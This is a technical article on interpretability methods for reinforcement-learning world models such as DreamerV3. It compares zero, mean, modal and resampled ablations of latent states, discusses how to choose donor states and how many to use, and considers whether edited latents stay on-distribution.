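Edits to part of *z* should overwrite whole variables, because a range of coordinates may cover only part of one. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, a software library for inspecting and editing world models. The library defines ablation as setting a chosen subset of coordinates to zero, and users can select a range of latent dimensions, such as 0 to 10. But the implementation described in PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell* stores *z* as one flat vector, so a range of ten entries covers only ten of the first variable's 32 slots. If the variable's 1 is in one of those ten slots, the edit sets the whole variable to zero; otherwise it changes nothing. If the variable took each of its 32 values equally often, the ablation would change *z* in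 31% of states and do nothing in the rest, and an average over all states would hide this.

### Zeroing the logits or zeroing the sample

The encoder does not output *z* directly. It gets there in four steps:

1. The network outputs 1,024 logits, one for each option of each variable.
2. A softmax turns the logits for each variable into probabilities.
3. The model draws one option per variable at random.
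4. It writes a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others.

In the DreamerV2 paper, Hafner and colleagues compress most of this into one line of pseudocode, `one_hot(draw(logits))`. (Another line then adds the probabilities and subtracts them again. This lets a training signal through the random draw and leaves the values unchanged.)

Writing zeros at step 1 makes all the logits equal, so every option gets a probability of 1/32. The model then draws a uniformly random code, with a 1 in each row and a length of 5.66. Writing zeros at step 4 gives the empty grid. The phrase "we zero-ablated *z*" could describe either experiment.

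Zeroing the logits is in effect a resample ablation that draws from an invented uniform distribution, in which all 32³² (about 10⁴⁸) codes are equally likely. If the encoder picks one option of a variable in 90% of states, a uniform draw picks it only about 3% of the time. The resulting code has a valid form, but many of its options may be ones the encoder rarely picks. Like any resampling, this also needs repeated draws.

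The effect of using the mean also depends on the step at which it is inserted. *DreamingV2* describes its codes with a 32 × 32 matrix of probabilities, and a mean code is such a matrix, since its entries are nonnegative and each row adds up to 1. If the mean code replaces the probabilities before the draw, the sampled codes are valid and each variable takes each option at its natural frequency. But the variables are drawn independently, so if a door in one variable always comes with a handle in another, some sampled codes will contain a door without a handle. Copying the whole code from one donor keeps such pairs together.

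Averaging the logits gives yet another result. For example, if a variable has two options and the encoder gives the first option probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 in two reference states, the average probability is 0.745. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives 0.91, because a confident state has extreme logits, which pull the average further.

DreamerV2's code stores both the logits and the sample drawn from them in the latent state, but the actor and the recurrent update read only the sample. Overwriting the stored logits after the draw therefore has no effect on behaviour, and an experimenter could easily mistake this for evidence that *z* doesn't matter.

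WorldModelLens's standard sampling function for categorical latents uses a Gumbel-softmax relaxation, a smooth approximation to a random draw in which a row can hold several fractions instead of a single 1. The PyTorch implementation draws hard categories, as DreamerV2 does. Anyone who resamples codes with a relaxed sampler should round each row, or at least check it. Challagundla and colleagues demonstrated their full set of analyses on I-JEPA, which has continuous image embeddings, and left full-scale Dreamer for later work, so their demonstration would not have exposed this problem.

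### What zeros mean in the recurrent state

The recurrent state has no such obvious rule to break. Dreamer computes *h* with a gated recurrent unit, which blends each old value with a new candidate:

$$
h_t = u \odot c + (1 - u) \odot h_{t-1}
$$

The gate *u* lies between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means unit-by-unit multiplication. In the usual design, tanh keeps the candidate *c* between −1 and 1. A weighted average of two numbers in that range stays in the range, so every unit of *h* does too if it starts the episode there. A unit that tracked the distance to a door, as in the earlier example, would have to store it on a smaller scale. PyTorch's version of the unit also accepts SiLU and ReLU, which have no upper limit and therefore remove the bound.

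Zero and the mean always fall within a unit's range, so passing a range check is almost no evidence that the ablated state is a normal one. For example, a unit that is almost always near −0.9 or 0.9 can have a mean near 0, a value it may only take while switching between the two.

However, zero can have a definite meaning in *h* if episodes begin there. DreamerV2's code starts each episode with zeros in both *h* and *z*. XuanCe by default learns a single starting vector for *h* during training, passes it through a tanh, and uses it for every episode. It computes the starting *z* from this *h* with the dynamics predictor, without random sampling. With the learned vector switched off, *h* starts from zeros, but *z* still comes from the dynamics predictor, so an all-zero latent is not XuanCe's reset state in either setting.

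The DreamerV3 paper does not reliably show which convention a particular agent follows. PyTorch warns that the code maintained by the algorithm's author keeps changing and that its presets can differ from the published protocol, so the experimenter has to check the version that trained the agent. WorldModelLens makes this easier because every model connected to it must supply a function that returns its initial state.

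If the reset state is all zeros, what an edit does depends on how much of the latent it covers and when it happens:

- **Zeros in the previous *h* and the previous *z*, before the recurrent update.** The update receives the latent it would receive at the start of an episode. The encoder then adds the current image. The agent in the maze has lost the door it passed two turns ago, but still sees the blank wall. The last action needs the same treatment as in a real reset, where XuanCe, for one, sets it to zero.
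- **Zeros in the previous *h* alone.** The update combines an empty memory with a code from the middle of an episode, which a normal reset never does.
- **Zeros in some units of *h*.** The remaining units still carry the history of the episode, so the model doesn't receive a reset. It receives a partly damaged memory.
- **Zeros in *h* and *z* just before the actor.** The actor never receives the reset state in normal operation, because the recurrent update and the encoder run first. The zeros are off-distribution for the actor even though they are routine for the recurrent update.

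The reset also means different things in different versions of Dreamer. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV2 on 50-step clips, with starting points drawn uniformly from within each episode. The code starts from zeros whenever a clip comes without an earlier state. In a 1,000-step episode, only about one clip in a thousand starts at the first step, so the model mostly learned to treat a zero latent as "history unknown". Hafner and colleagues describe starting DreamerV3's clips from latents stored in its replay buffer, so its reset state should be much more specific to real episode beginnings.

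An experimenter who wants a fixed baseline for the whole memory can replace it with the model's own reset state, whether that is zeros or a learned vector. This is a form of zero ablation that uses a state the recurrent update has processed before. In Li and Janson's terms, the reset both deletes the history and spoofs a fresh start, so it isn't neutral. If an agent always begins an episode by looking around the room, it will probably do so after the edit, and it would be wrong to conclude that the deleted memory had been suppressing this habit.

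### Means for a step or phase of the episode

The mean of *h* looks safer than zero because it comes from data, but a single mean over all time steps combines states that no moment of an episode combines. Suppose an agent has to find a key and then unlock a door, and one unit of *h* is at −0.8 before it has the key and 0.8 afterwards. The agent searches for 90 steps and needs another 10 to reach the door. The overall mean is

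$$
0.9 \times (-0.8) + 0.1 \times 0.8 = -0.64
$$

The overall mean depends on how long the agent spends in each phase. A better policy that finds the key in 10 steps would move this mean to 0, even though the unit would still represent the key in the same way. The mean also gives more weight to long episodes, which in this task are the ones where the agent got lost.

One remedy is to take a separate mean for each time step *t*, over the set *E*ₜ of episodes that are still running at that step:

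$$
\mu_t = \frac{1}{|E_t|} \sum_{e \in E_t} h_t^{(e)}
$$

The experimenter then writes μₜ into a recipient at step *t*. This works well when episodes progress at a similar pace, as when a simulated robot starts every episode in nearly the same pose and has a fixed time to act. It works badly in the key task, where one agent may be at the door at step 50 while another is still searching. By step 200, only the episodes that went wrong are still running, so μ₂₀₀ averages the memory of lost agents alone.

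For tasks like that, it is better to average by phase. The phases should come from events in the environment, such as picking up the key. Clustering the recurrent states would be circular, because the clusters would be made from the information that the ablation is supposed to test. To keep long episodes from dominating, average within each episode first and then across episodes:

$$
\mu_p = \frac{1}{|E_p|} \sum_{e \in E_p} \left( \frac{1}{|T_{e,p}|} \sum_{t \in T_{e,p}} h_t^{(e)} \right)
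$$

Here *E*ₚ is the set of episodes that reach phase *p*, and *T*ₑ,ₚ is the set of steps that episode *e* spends in that phase. Narrower phases, such as "1 to 5 steps after picking up the key", mix fewer kinds of state but leave fewer states in each average.

Using phase means changes what the ablation tests, as well as the quality of the baseline. The replacement now depends on the recipient's phase, so it leaves information about the phase in place, which makes the ablation partial in Li and Janson's terms. In the key task, the unit's phase mean is −0.8 before the key and 0.8 after it. Replacing the unit with that mean changes nothing, so the one unit that tracks the key appears to be irrelevant. The experimenter needs a mean across phases or a donor from another phase to test whether *h* tells the actor which phase it is in, but the phase mean is the right choice for testing what else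 *h* contributes within a phase.

The same division partly helps with *z*. Variables usually take fewer options within one phase, so the mean code is longer. If every variable narrows from 32 equally frequent options to two, the length of the mean code rises from 1 to 4. However finely the phases are divided, the mean is still a blend of options for any variable that varies within them.

### The most frequent code as a constant baseline

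There is a constant that keeps the form of a code. For each variable, take the option that occurs most often in the reference set, and write a 1 there:

$$
z^{\text{mode}}_i = \text{one-hot}\Bigl(\arg\max_k\, \bar z_{i,k}\Bigr)
$$

where $\bar z_{i,k}$ is the mean code's entry for option *k* of variable *i*. This *modal code* has length 5.66, like any real code. It is also the valid code closest to the mean, so it amounts to mean ablation followed by rounding. Like the mean, it needs only one run per recipient.

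Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed a similar idea for language models, *peak ablation*, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort a neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and set the neuron to the value at the centre of the fullest bin. They suppose that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing it responds to, and moves away from it when a relevant feature appears. Any constant removes the neuron's information, but a constant far from the default also adds noise to the later layers. This is close to the distinction between deletion and spoofing.

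They tested the method on four transformers by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons, in steps of 10%, until none remained. With half of the neurons ablated, three of the models had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (next word) | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large (masked word) | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
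| ViT Base (image class) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the two language models, by a small margin, and made no significant difference in the image model. With 90% of the neurons ablated in RoBERTa, it did worse than the other methods, at 6.4% compared with 11.2% for zeros and 10.5% for means. The small margins are unsurprising because most of the neurons had a symmetric distribution around zero, so the peak and the mean were both close to zero.

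The poor results for resampling are weak evidence about how it would work in a world model, because Pochinkov and colleagues took their donor values from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text and random pixels rather than from ordinary inputs. An equivalent experiment on Dreamer would take donor states from an agent whose observations were random noise.

A modal value is easier to justify in a one-hot code than in the neurons they studied. Categorical options need no bins, so the result doesn't depend on bin width. Zero and the mean are also worse alternatives here, because neither is a valid one-hot code, whereas both were possible values for most of those neurons. But whether the modal code works as well in a world model depends on how the model uses the variables, and it can fail in several ways.

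Choosing the most frequent option for each variable separately can produce a code that never occurred in the reference set. Suppose there are three variables with options A and B, and the set contains AAB, ABA and BAA equally often. A is the most frequent option in every position, so the modal code is AAA, which is not in the set. Choosing the most frequent whole code would avoid this, but with 32 variables few codes are likely to repeat exactly. A practical substitute is to score each recorded code by adding up the frequencies of its options, each measured within its own variable, and use the code with the highest score. On average, that code matches a randomly chosen code from the set in more variables than any other recorded code does.

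If a variable uses 32 options almost equally, its mode is not meaningful, because the most common option may lead by only a handful of states and a new reference set would produce a different one. If one option instead accounts for 90% of states, writing it in leaves 90% of recipients unchanged. The average effect will then be small even if the variable determines the action in the rest, so it helps to report the effect separately for the recipients that the edit changed.

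The modal code also describes a specific situation, the most common one, which in a maze might be a blank wall. If the agent faces a door, writing the modal code into its latent replaces the door with a wall. An uninformative value would leave unspecified what the agent faces, but a one-hot variable has no such value unless one of its options came to serve that purpose during training.

### Latents in other world models

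Earlier agents such as PlaNet and the first Dreamer drew a continuous *z* from a Gaussian distribution, so any list of real numbers is valid in form, including zeros and the mean. Averaging still shortens *z*. If *z* has 30 independent components with mean 0 and variance 1, a typical sample has length √30, about 5.5, while the mean has length 0.

TD-MPC2 does not sample its latent. It divides the latent into groups of eight numbers and applies a softmax to each group, so the numbers in a group are positive and add up to 1. Replacing a group with zeros after the softmax breaks this constraint, but setting the softmax's inputs to zero gives 1/8 in every position, which is valid. The mean is also valid, because an average of such groups still consists of positive numbers that add up to 1. The mean of one-hot groups, by contrast, is usually invalid, because each group must contain a single 1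 and zeros elsewhere. Both the mean and the uniform 1/8 values may still be unusual for TD-MPC2 if the trained model keeps most groups close to one-hot.

MuZero, a DeepMind agent that searches ahead with a learned model in board games and Atari, rescales each latent so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1. An all-zero latent has no entry at 1, and rescaling it would mean dividing zero by zero. A mean stays between the limits but usually reaches neither. Rescaling the mean restores the format but can enlarge small differences between entries. The average of (0, 0.4, 1) and (1, 0.4, 0) is (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), which becomes (1, 0, 1), so a difference of 0.1 becomes 1, the largest the latent can express. Not every implementation rescales latents. The code documented in OpenDILab's *stochastic muzero model* leaves its state-normalisation option off by default, so the setting needs checking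 before anyone decides which values are valid.

As Challagundla and colleagues summarise it, IRIS turns each image into a sequence of tokens from a learned codebook and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. Each token has an index and a vector stored under that index. Setting the indices to 0 inserts whatever entry 0 represents, perhaps a patch of sky, while setting the vectors to zero inserts a vector that may not be in the codebook. Averaging indices is meaningless because entry 6 has no special relation to entries 3 and 9, and averaging vectors produces a blend that usually matches no entry. A token from another image is valid by itself, and so is the most frequent token.

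| Component | Zeros | Mean | Resampled value | Constant that keeps the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code *z*, after the draw | Empty rows, length 0 | A blend that sampling never produces; length 1 with 32 equally frequent options | Valid by itself, length 5.66 | Modal code, or the recorded code closest to it |
| Logits of *z*, before the draw | A uniformly random code | A random code, with extra weight on confident states | A new draw from the donor's probabilities | Not applicable, since the draw is random |
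| Recurrent state *h* | In range; part of a reset in some implementations | In range; mixes phases unless taken within one | Valid by itself if copied whole | The reset value of *h*, together with the reset *z*, before the recurrent update |
| *h* and *z* together | A reset, if episodes start from zeros and the edit precedes the update | *h* in range, *z* a blend | Valid if both come from the same state | The model's own reset state, before the recurrent update |
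| Gaussian *z* | Valid in form, but shorter than a typical sample | Valid in form, but shorter than a typical sample | Valid by itself | Mean |
| TD-MPC2 latent | Invalid: groups must add up to 1 | Valid in form | Valid | Mean, or 1/8 in every position |
| MuZero latent, if rescaled | Invalid: no entry equals 1 | Usually invalid until rescaled | Valid | Rescaled mean |
| IRIS token | As an index, an arbitrary real token; as a vector, usually not a token | As an index, meaningless; as a vector, a blend | Valid by itself | Most frequent token |

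## Choosing the donor state for a resample ablation

A resampled value is valid by itself in nearly every kind of latent, whereas zeros and means often aren't. Whether it fits the rest of the recipient state depends on the donor. There are at least five ways to take a value from another situation, and the table orders them by how many natural combinations of values they keep intact.

| Procedure | Combinations that stay natural | What the new value retains about the recipient |
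|---|---|---|
| Each variable from its own donor | None | Nothing |
| A whole component, such as *z*, from one random donor | Those inside the component | Nothing |
| A whole component from a donor matched on time, place or recent actions | Also those between the component and the matched properties | The matched properties |
| A whole component from a replay with one fact changed | Nearly all, except those that involve the fact | Everything but the fact and its consequences |
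| The whole latent from one donor | All | Nothing, unless the donor is a matched one |

Copying the whole latent avoids hybrid states, but it doesn't show which part of the latent was responsible for the donor's behavior. A Dreamer actor that receives a donor's *h* and *z* simply acts as it would have in the donor's situation. The procedure is still a good check on the code. If it doesn't reproduce the donor's action probabilities, the edit is in the wrong place. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* includes a check of this kind. Adding the full difference between two recurrent states to the first one reproduced the second state and its rollout, within numerical tolerance, in all 1,536 evaluations on newly trained models.

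### Separate donors and shared donors

Suppose *z* contains two binary variables, *a* for "door ahead" and *b* for "handle within reach". In the reference states, they always agree and each is 0 half the time, so only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. If we draw a separate donor for each variable, all four pairs are equally likely, so half of the edited codes contain a mismatched pair, (0, 1) or (1, 0). Taking both variables from the same donor prevents this.

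The contradictions also distort the measured effect. Suppose the recipient is at a door, with the pair (1, 1). The actor reaches for the handle at (1, 1), turns round at (0, 0), and spins on the spot at the contradictory pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). With shared donors, the action changes in 50% of runs, always to turning round. With separate donors, it changes in 75% of runs, and two-thirds of those changes are to spinning, which the agent never does in the reference states.

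In causal scrubbing, resampled components can share a donor or have separate ones. The method's developers consider both choices reasonable, as tests of slightly different hypotheses. Separate donors allow more swaps, so they test the stronger claim that neither the components nor the agreement between them matters. By default, unimportant components share a donor if they feed the same later component and have separate donors if they feed different ones.

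The developers had two reasons for not sampling every part separately. First, the parts aren't fixed, because the same network can be rewritten with different ones. In the door example, *a* and *b* can be replaced with their sum, which is always 0 or 2, and their difference, which is always 0. Drawing the sum and the difference from separate donors never produces a contradiction, although the rewritten network computes the same thing. Second, the developers want the network's inputs to stay "somewhat reasonable", with some of their usual correlations, though they aren't sure which correlations matter. To keep the loss from becoming very high, someone who started by sampling every part separately would soon have to add claims about which parts belong together.

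In Dreamer, the actor's first layer takes all of *z* as input, so the causal scrubbing default is to resample the whole code from one donor state. A second run with separate donors for different parts of the code is still useful. If separate donors disturb the agent much more than a shared donor does, the extra disturbance comes from breaking up combinations of values in *z*.

A shared donor preserves only the combinations among the values being replaced. If the edit covers only *b*, *a* keeps the recipient's value, and half of the pairs are contradictory again. The same mismatch occurs on a larger scale when a code from a random corridor is combined with the recipient's *h*. Yao and colleagues give a similar warning about their own experiments, in which they restore one component of an edited state. The result is a hybrid, and the swap may change how well the components fit together.

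### A draw from the model's own prior

Statisticians faced this problem earlier, when measuring how much a predictive model relies on each input. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) divides the methods that avoid retraining into two families. Marginal resampling draws a new value from the input's overall distribution, which is like using a random donor. Conditional resampling draws it from the input's distribution given the other inputs, so the combination stays realistic.

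Conditional resampling needs something to draw from. Li and Janson note that the conditional distribution is often intractable and that researchers approximate it, for instance by redrawing a pixel given only a small patch around it. The full title of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) adds that variable importance "Requires at least One More Model". A recurrent state-space model already contains the extra model. Its dynamics predictor learned to predict *z* from *h*, so an experimenter can replace the posterior code with a draw from the prior:

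$$
z'_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t,\, z'_t)
$$

The edit leaves the recurrent state *h* unchanged. Given *h*, the new code is independent of the current image, so the edit removes the information that image added and keeps what *h* already predicted. In the maze, the agent acts on a view predicted from *h* instead of the current image.

This baseline suits a Dreamer actor particularly well. The first step of every imagined rollout combines an *h* computed from a real latent with a *z* drawn from the prior, and the actor trained on millions of such steps. The actor did not train on states that combine *h* with a code from a random donor. The decoder and the reward head trained on posterior states, so the argument doesn't extend to them.

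The size of the edit depends on how surprising the image was. Averaged over the observations *x* that could follow a given *h*, the divergence between posterior and prior splits into two parts:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(z \mid h, x)\,\|\,p(z \mid h)\bigr] = I(z; x \mid h) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl[\bar q(z \mid h)\,\|\,p(z \mid h)\bigr]
$$

Here $\bar q$ is the posterior averaged over those observations. The first part is the information about the observation that the code carries beyond *h*, which the experimenter wants to delete. The second is the dynamics predictor's error, which is a source of spoofing.

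Some of that error arises because the model draws each variable independently. Suppose *h* doesn't determine whether the agent is about to see a door or a wall. The predictor gives *a* and *b* a probability of one half each, so half of the draws are contradictory, just as with separate donors. Even if each probability is perfect, this adds log 2, about 0.69 nats, to the second part. A prior draw is therefore compatible with memory, but its variables may contradict each other. The actor was at least trained on such codes, because imagination produces them in the same way.

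When the posterior diverges little from the predictor's distribution, replacing *z* with a draw from the predictor removes almost no information. For example, if the predictor gives a wall a probability of 99%, 99 draws in 100 will still contain the wall, and the agent will nearly always act as before, even if the actor uses *z*. It helps to report the effect separately for moments of high and low divergence, and to compare it with the effect of drawing a second code from the posterior, which also sometimes changes the action.

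A prior draw can't test information that is already in *h*. If the agent saw a door two turns ago and remembers it, *h* still encodes the door after the edit, and the predictor may write it into the new *z* as well. The edit also can't show whether the actor reads a remembered fact from *h* or from its copy in *z*. A code from a random donor can separate the two, but it creates a hybrid state.

To remove older observations, the experimenter can go back several steps and, from that point on, sample latents from the prior while feeding in the recorded actions. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same mechanism during training to advance the model's memory without observations, feeding in the sampled prior latent in place of the encoder's features. The recorded actions still leak information about the removed observations.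 If the agent turned left because it saw a door, the history still contains the left turn after the image of the door is removed.

### Studies that withhold observations

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, come closest to using this baseline on an acting agent. To help DreamerV3 cope with a faulty camera, they have the agent reject any image that reconstructs more than five standard deviations worse than usual and act on the latent its world model predicted. In a simulated four-lane driving task, this agent scored higher than the alternatives under every type of corruption they tried, so an actor can drive on predicted latents at least some of the time. But the predictions gradually drift from the real situation, and the agent has to realign its memory when it accepts an image again.

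Zollicoffer and colleagues compared predicted codes with codes from corrupted images. To explain a decision, a researcher would have to compare the predicted codes with codes from clean images, because only that comparison shows what the image contributed.

*From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tests a team of agents that share a recurrent state-space model by setting one agent's audio to zeros on a random half of the steps. The success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.2%. The paper credits the recurrent state with carrying the belief about the target forward. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the agents' other inputs stayed intact and the encoder could have treated the zeros as silence. The encoder still ran on the zeros, so this was zero ablation of an input and not a draw from the prior.

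*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) had already trained an agent that received the real observation only with some probability at each step, and otherwise received its world model's prediction. Because this substitution happened during training, the world model learned to fill in the missing observations. The results therefore don't show how an agent trained with every observation would respond to losing one.

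Yao and colleagues did the reverse of the prior draw. After DreamerV3 had made four predictions without observations, they patched information from the real image into *z*, left *h* unchanged, and measured how much the decoded picture improved. On scales from 0 to 100, the gain was 2.71 points in the survival game Crafter, 1.06 in the platform game CoinRun and 0.52 in balancing a pole on a cart. The same kind of edit to STORM, a world model with a transformer memory, produced gains of 8.32, 6.17 and 12.05 points in the same three environments.

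The small DreamerV3 figures suggest that *h* already held most of what the decoder needed. CoinRun also left little room for improvement, since the model's unedited predictions were already about 94% accurate on development levels. The two directions of the experiment can also give different results because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, inserting the right value tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while removing it tests whether it is necessary. If *h* and *z* both carry a fact and the actor needs only one of them, removing the fact from *z* changes nothing, yet putting it into *z* alone can restore the behaviour. Yao and colleagues' gains all concern pictures. None of these studies measures how a prior draw changes an agent's choice on a clean image, though anyone with a trained Dreamer could test this with little effort.

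### What matching leaves in place

Without a learned prior, or when the edit concerns *h* itself, the experimenter can look for a recorded donor that resembles the recipient. The most obvious property to match is the last action, because a view that follows a left turn fits badly with a memory of having just turned right. The next properties to match are time and place, for the same reasons that favoured phase means over a single mean. Yao and colleagues found that a mistimed reference, taken from eight steps earlier, made the edited Crafter picture worse than no edit.

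Every matched property, however, is something the ablation fails to remove. Let *m* be the matched property, *A* the recipient's value and *A′* the value from a donor drawn at random among those with the same *m*. Then

$$
I(A; A') \;\le\; I(A; m) \;\le\; H(m)
$$

where *I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy. The two values can share only what *m* reveals. If the maze has eight equally common rooms, matching on the room leaves up to 3 bits about the recipient in place. The ablation has become partial, in Li and Janson's sense, and it can no longer show that the agent's choice depended on which room it was in.

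Matching also makes the edit smaller. For two normally distributed quantities with correlation *r*, drawing one conditional on the other multiplies its average squared change by 1 − *r*². At *r* = 0.8, that leaves 36% of the change an unmatched draw would make. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* gives the lower variance of conditional draws as the reason conditional importance scores fall as inputs become more correlated.

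Statistical papers disagree about which importance scores to distrust. *TRIP* (2025) simulated data with two correlated inputs and found much higher scores under unrestricted permutation than under conditional permutation, which shuffles an input only among cases with similar values of a correlated input. It calls the higher scores inflated because the model had to extrapolate to combinations absent from its training data. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that conditional permutation avoids most extrapolation but underestimates the input's importance. It cites earlier work that found that the conditional score estimates the same quantity as dropping the input, retraining the model and measuring the loss in accuracy.

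Matched donors usually measure the wrong quantity for explaining one agent. Suppose the actor in the door example reads only *b*, and an experimenter replaces *b* from donors matched on *a*. Because *a* and *b* always agree, every donor supplies the value that was already there, and *b* appears irrelevant. A retrained actor could have managed with *a*, but this one doesn't use it. Random donors for *b* reveal the dependence, but only through states in which *a* and *b* disagree, where the actor's response might be an accident. Replacing both variables from one donor keeps every state natural and shows that the pair matters, but not which of the two the actor reads.

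If two variables agree in every natural state, any experiment that separates them must create an unnatural state, whichever donor it uses. The experimenter can either settle for a claim about the pair as a whole, or separate the variables and accept some doubt about what the response means. A claim about the pair seems good enough for most questions about why an agent acted.

Close matching also leaves few donors for each recipient. With four possible actions, there are 1,024 possible sequences of the last five actions. If all were equally common, a set of 50,000 recorded states would contain about 49 donors for each sequence. Matching on the last eight actions gives 65,536 sequences, which brings the average below one donor. Approximate matching is the usual remedy, but *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* points out that, with many matching variables, the groups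 have to be so broad that substantial extrapolation can return.

Closely matching the donor doesn't eliminate spoofing either. Li and Janson tested circuits with both counterfactual donors and optimal constants. The constants removed at least as much information but caused much less damage, so some of the damage from the counterfactual donors must have come from spoofing.

A sensible compromise is to match the donor to the original state on the last action and on whatever the question takes for granted, and to let everything else vary. For the question "did the agent turn left because of the door?", the door has to vary but the room can stay the same. *xplainfi* (2026), a statistics package for measuring the importance of a model's inputs, allows any set of variables as the conditioning set, and donor matching should be equally flexible. Comparing a looser match with a tighter one is informative,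 but a difference between them is hard to interpret. The effect may shrink under the tighter match because it deletes less information or because it spoofs less, and the two effect sizes alone aren't enough to determine which.

### Donors chosen to test a prediction

A donor code can spoof the agent into acting as if it were in the donor's situation. This is a nuisance in an ablation, but an interchange intervention depends on it. If the actor uses *z* to detect a door ahead, then replacing *z* with a code from a situation with a door should make the agent reach for a handle.

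The cleanest donor is a replay with one fact changed. In a simulator, one can save the environment's state, change the fact, repeat the same actions and record the latent. If the change happens just before the current observation, *h* is identical in both runs and only *z* differs. An earlier change also affects *h*, but the old actions may no longer make sense. For example, the agent can't walk through a door that is now locked. Posterior codes are sampled, so the two runs should use the same random numbers. A third run with nothing changed except the random numbers shows how much the codes vary from sampling alone.

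*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* builds its pairs in this way for two colliding discs. The two runs share a history until the second changes one velocity component of one disc, leaving all positions and all other velocity components unchanged at that instant. The simulator supplies the correct future for comparison. The paper also tests edits that should fail because they target the wrong disc, target the wrong time, or have the same size but a random direction. The random edits didn't reach the target on any of three newly trained models. Edits to a disc's position failed the corresponding controls, so the paper doesn't count them as targeted edits, regardless of their effect on the rollout.

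Controls of this kind matter because a damaged agent sometimes does the predicted thing by accident. If an agent with four actions chose at random after damage, it would match the prediction in one case out of four, and in ten cases out of ten about once in a million experiments. But a damaged agent may well default to one action instead. Swapping in both directions guards against that because the two swaps should produce different actions. The door code should make an agent at a wall reach out, and the wall code should make an agent at a door turn round.

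Random donors are better for testing the claim that a component does not matter. An interchange varies only one fact, so if it has no effect, the component might still carry other facts. For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend narrow changes for exploring what each component tracks, and a wide range of inputs for confirming that nothing outside a proposed circuit is needed.

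*Causal Abstraction* (2023) reserves the term "interchange intervention" for studying which concepts a network's activations represent, and discusses ablation separately. An experimenter who can predict the new action should choose the donor and test the prediction, but one who can predict only whether something will change should draw donors at random.

### How many donors to average over

The number of donors needed depends on whether the question concerns one decision or a population of decisions. For a single decision, the choice of donor is the only source of variation if the experimenter compares the actor's probabilities instead of sampled actions. In the earlier distance example, one random donor in four made the agent reach for a handle. Five donors would miss that effect 24% of the time, and 15 donors, the number McGrath and colleagues used, would miss it about 1% of the time. Estimating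 the proportion takes more donors. With 15, the standard error is 11 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes 75.

For an average over many decisions, let *n* be the number of recipients and *k* the number of donors for each. If the draws are independent, the variance of the estimate is

$$
\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{recipients}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{donors}}}{nk}
$$

If the total number of runs, *nk*, is fixed, the second term is fixed and the first falls as *n* grows. It is therefore best to use as many recipients as possible, with one donor each, provided that adding a recipient takes no more work than adding a donor.

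In practice, the draws are rarely independent. Neighbouring steps of an episode are nearly identical, so a thousand recipients from ten episodes provide far less information than a thousand from a thousand episodes. Yao and colleagues therefore average within each episode or game level before averaging across them, and they resample whole episodes or levels to compute confidence intervals. Donors should also come from different episodes than their recipients, or the "random" value may be almost the same as the original.

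Draws from the prior also need averaging, since each is a new sample. Yao and colleagues repeated their edits with three sets of random numbers, and the average gain over the eight steps after the DreamerV3 edit in Crafter was 1.07, 1.43 and 1.21 points. The direction of the effect was stable, but the size measured in a single run could have differed from the three-run average by about 15%.

An experiment should report the spread of results across donors as well as the average. *xplainfi* can return quantiles of its importance scores across repeated resamples, and *TRIP* plots the spread of scores averaged over 25 permutations. For an agent, the spread can matter more than the mean, because an average change of 25% might mean that every donor made the agent slightly more likely to reach for the handle, or that one donor in four made it certain to. In the second case, the next step is to look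 at what those donors have in common.

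## Checking whether the edited latent is still on-distribution

Copying a value from a real state can still produce a latent unlike any the agent has met, as with the mismatched door and handle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this can happen for almost any shape a set of natural states might form.

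Two coordinates are enough to see why. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. Take a donor at (*r*, 0) and a recipient at (0, *r*), both on the edge. Copying the donor's first coordinate into the recipient gives the point (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

$$
\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41\,r
$$

Both coordinates have values that occur naturally, but the point is well outside the disc.

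A set of states is closed under swaps only if it contains every combination of its coordinates' values, because an experimenter can build any combination by copying in one coordinate at a time. The only convex sets with this property are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The states of two correlated units form something more like a tilted ellipse, so some swaps must produce states outside it.

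Taken literally, the theorem never rules out a swap in DreamerV3's *z*, because the 1% of uniform probability in the encoder makes every code possible with every *h*. Swapping whole variables therefore never leaves the set of possible states. It is more useful to measure how typical the edited state is.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common edits move the activations of Llama language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

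- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few features in a learned dictionary, and the rebuilt version replaces the original.
- Distributed alignment search learns a change of coordinates that gives one variable of a proposed explanation its own coordinates, then swaps those between inputs.

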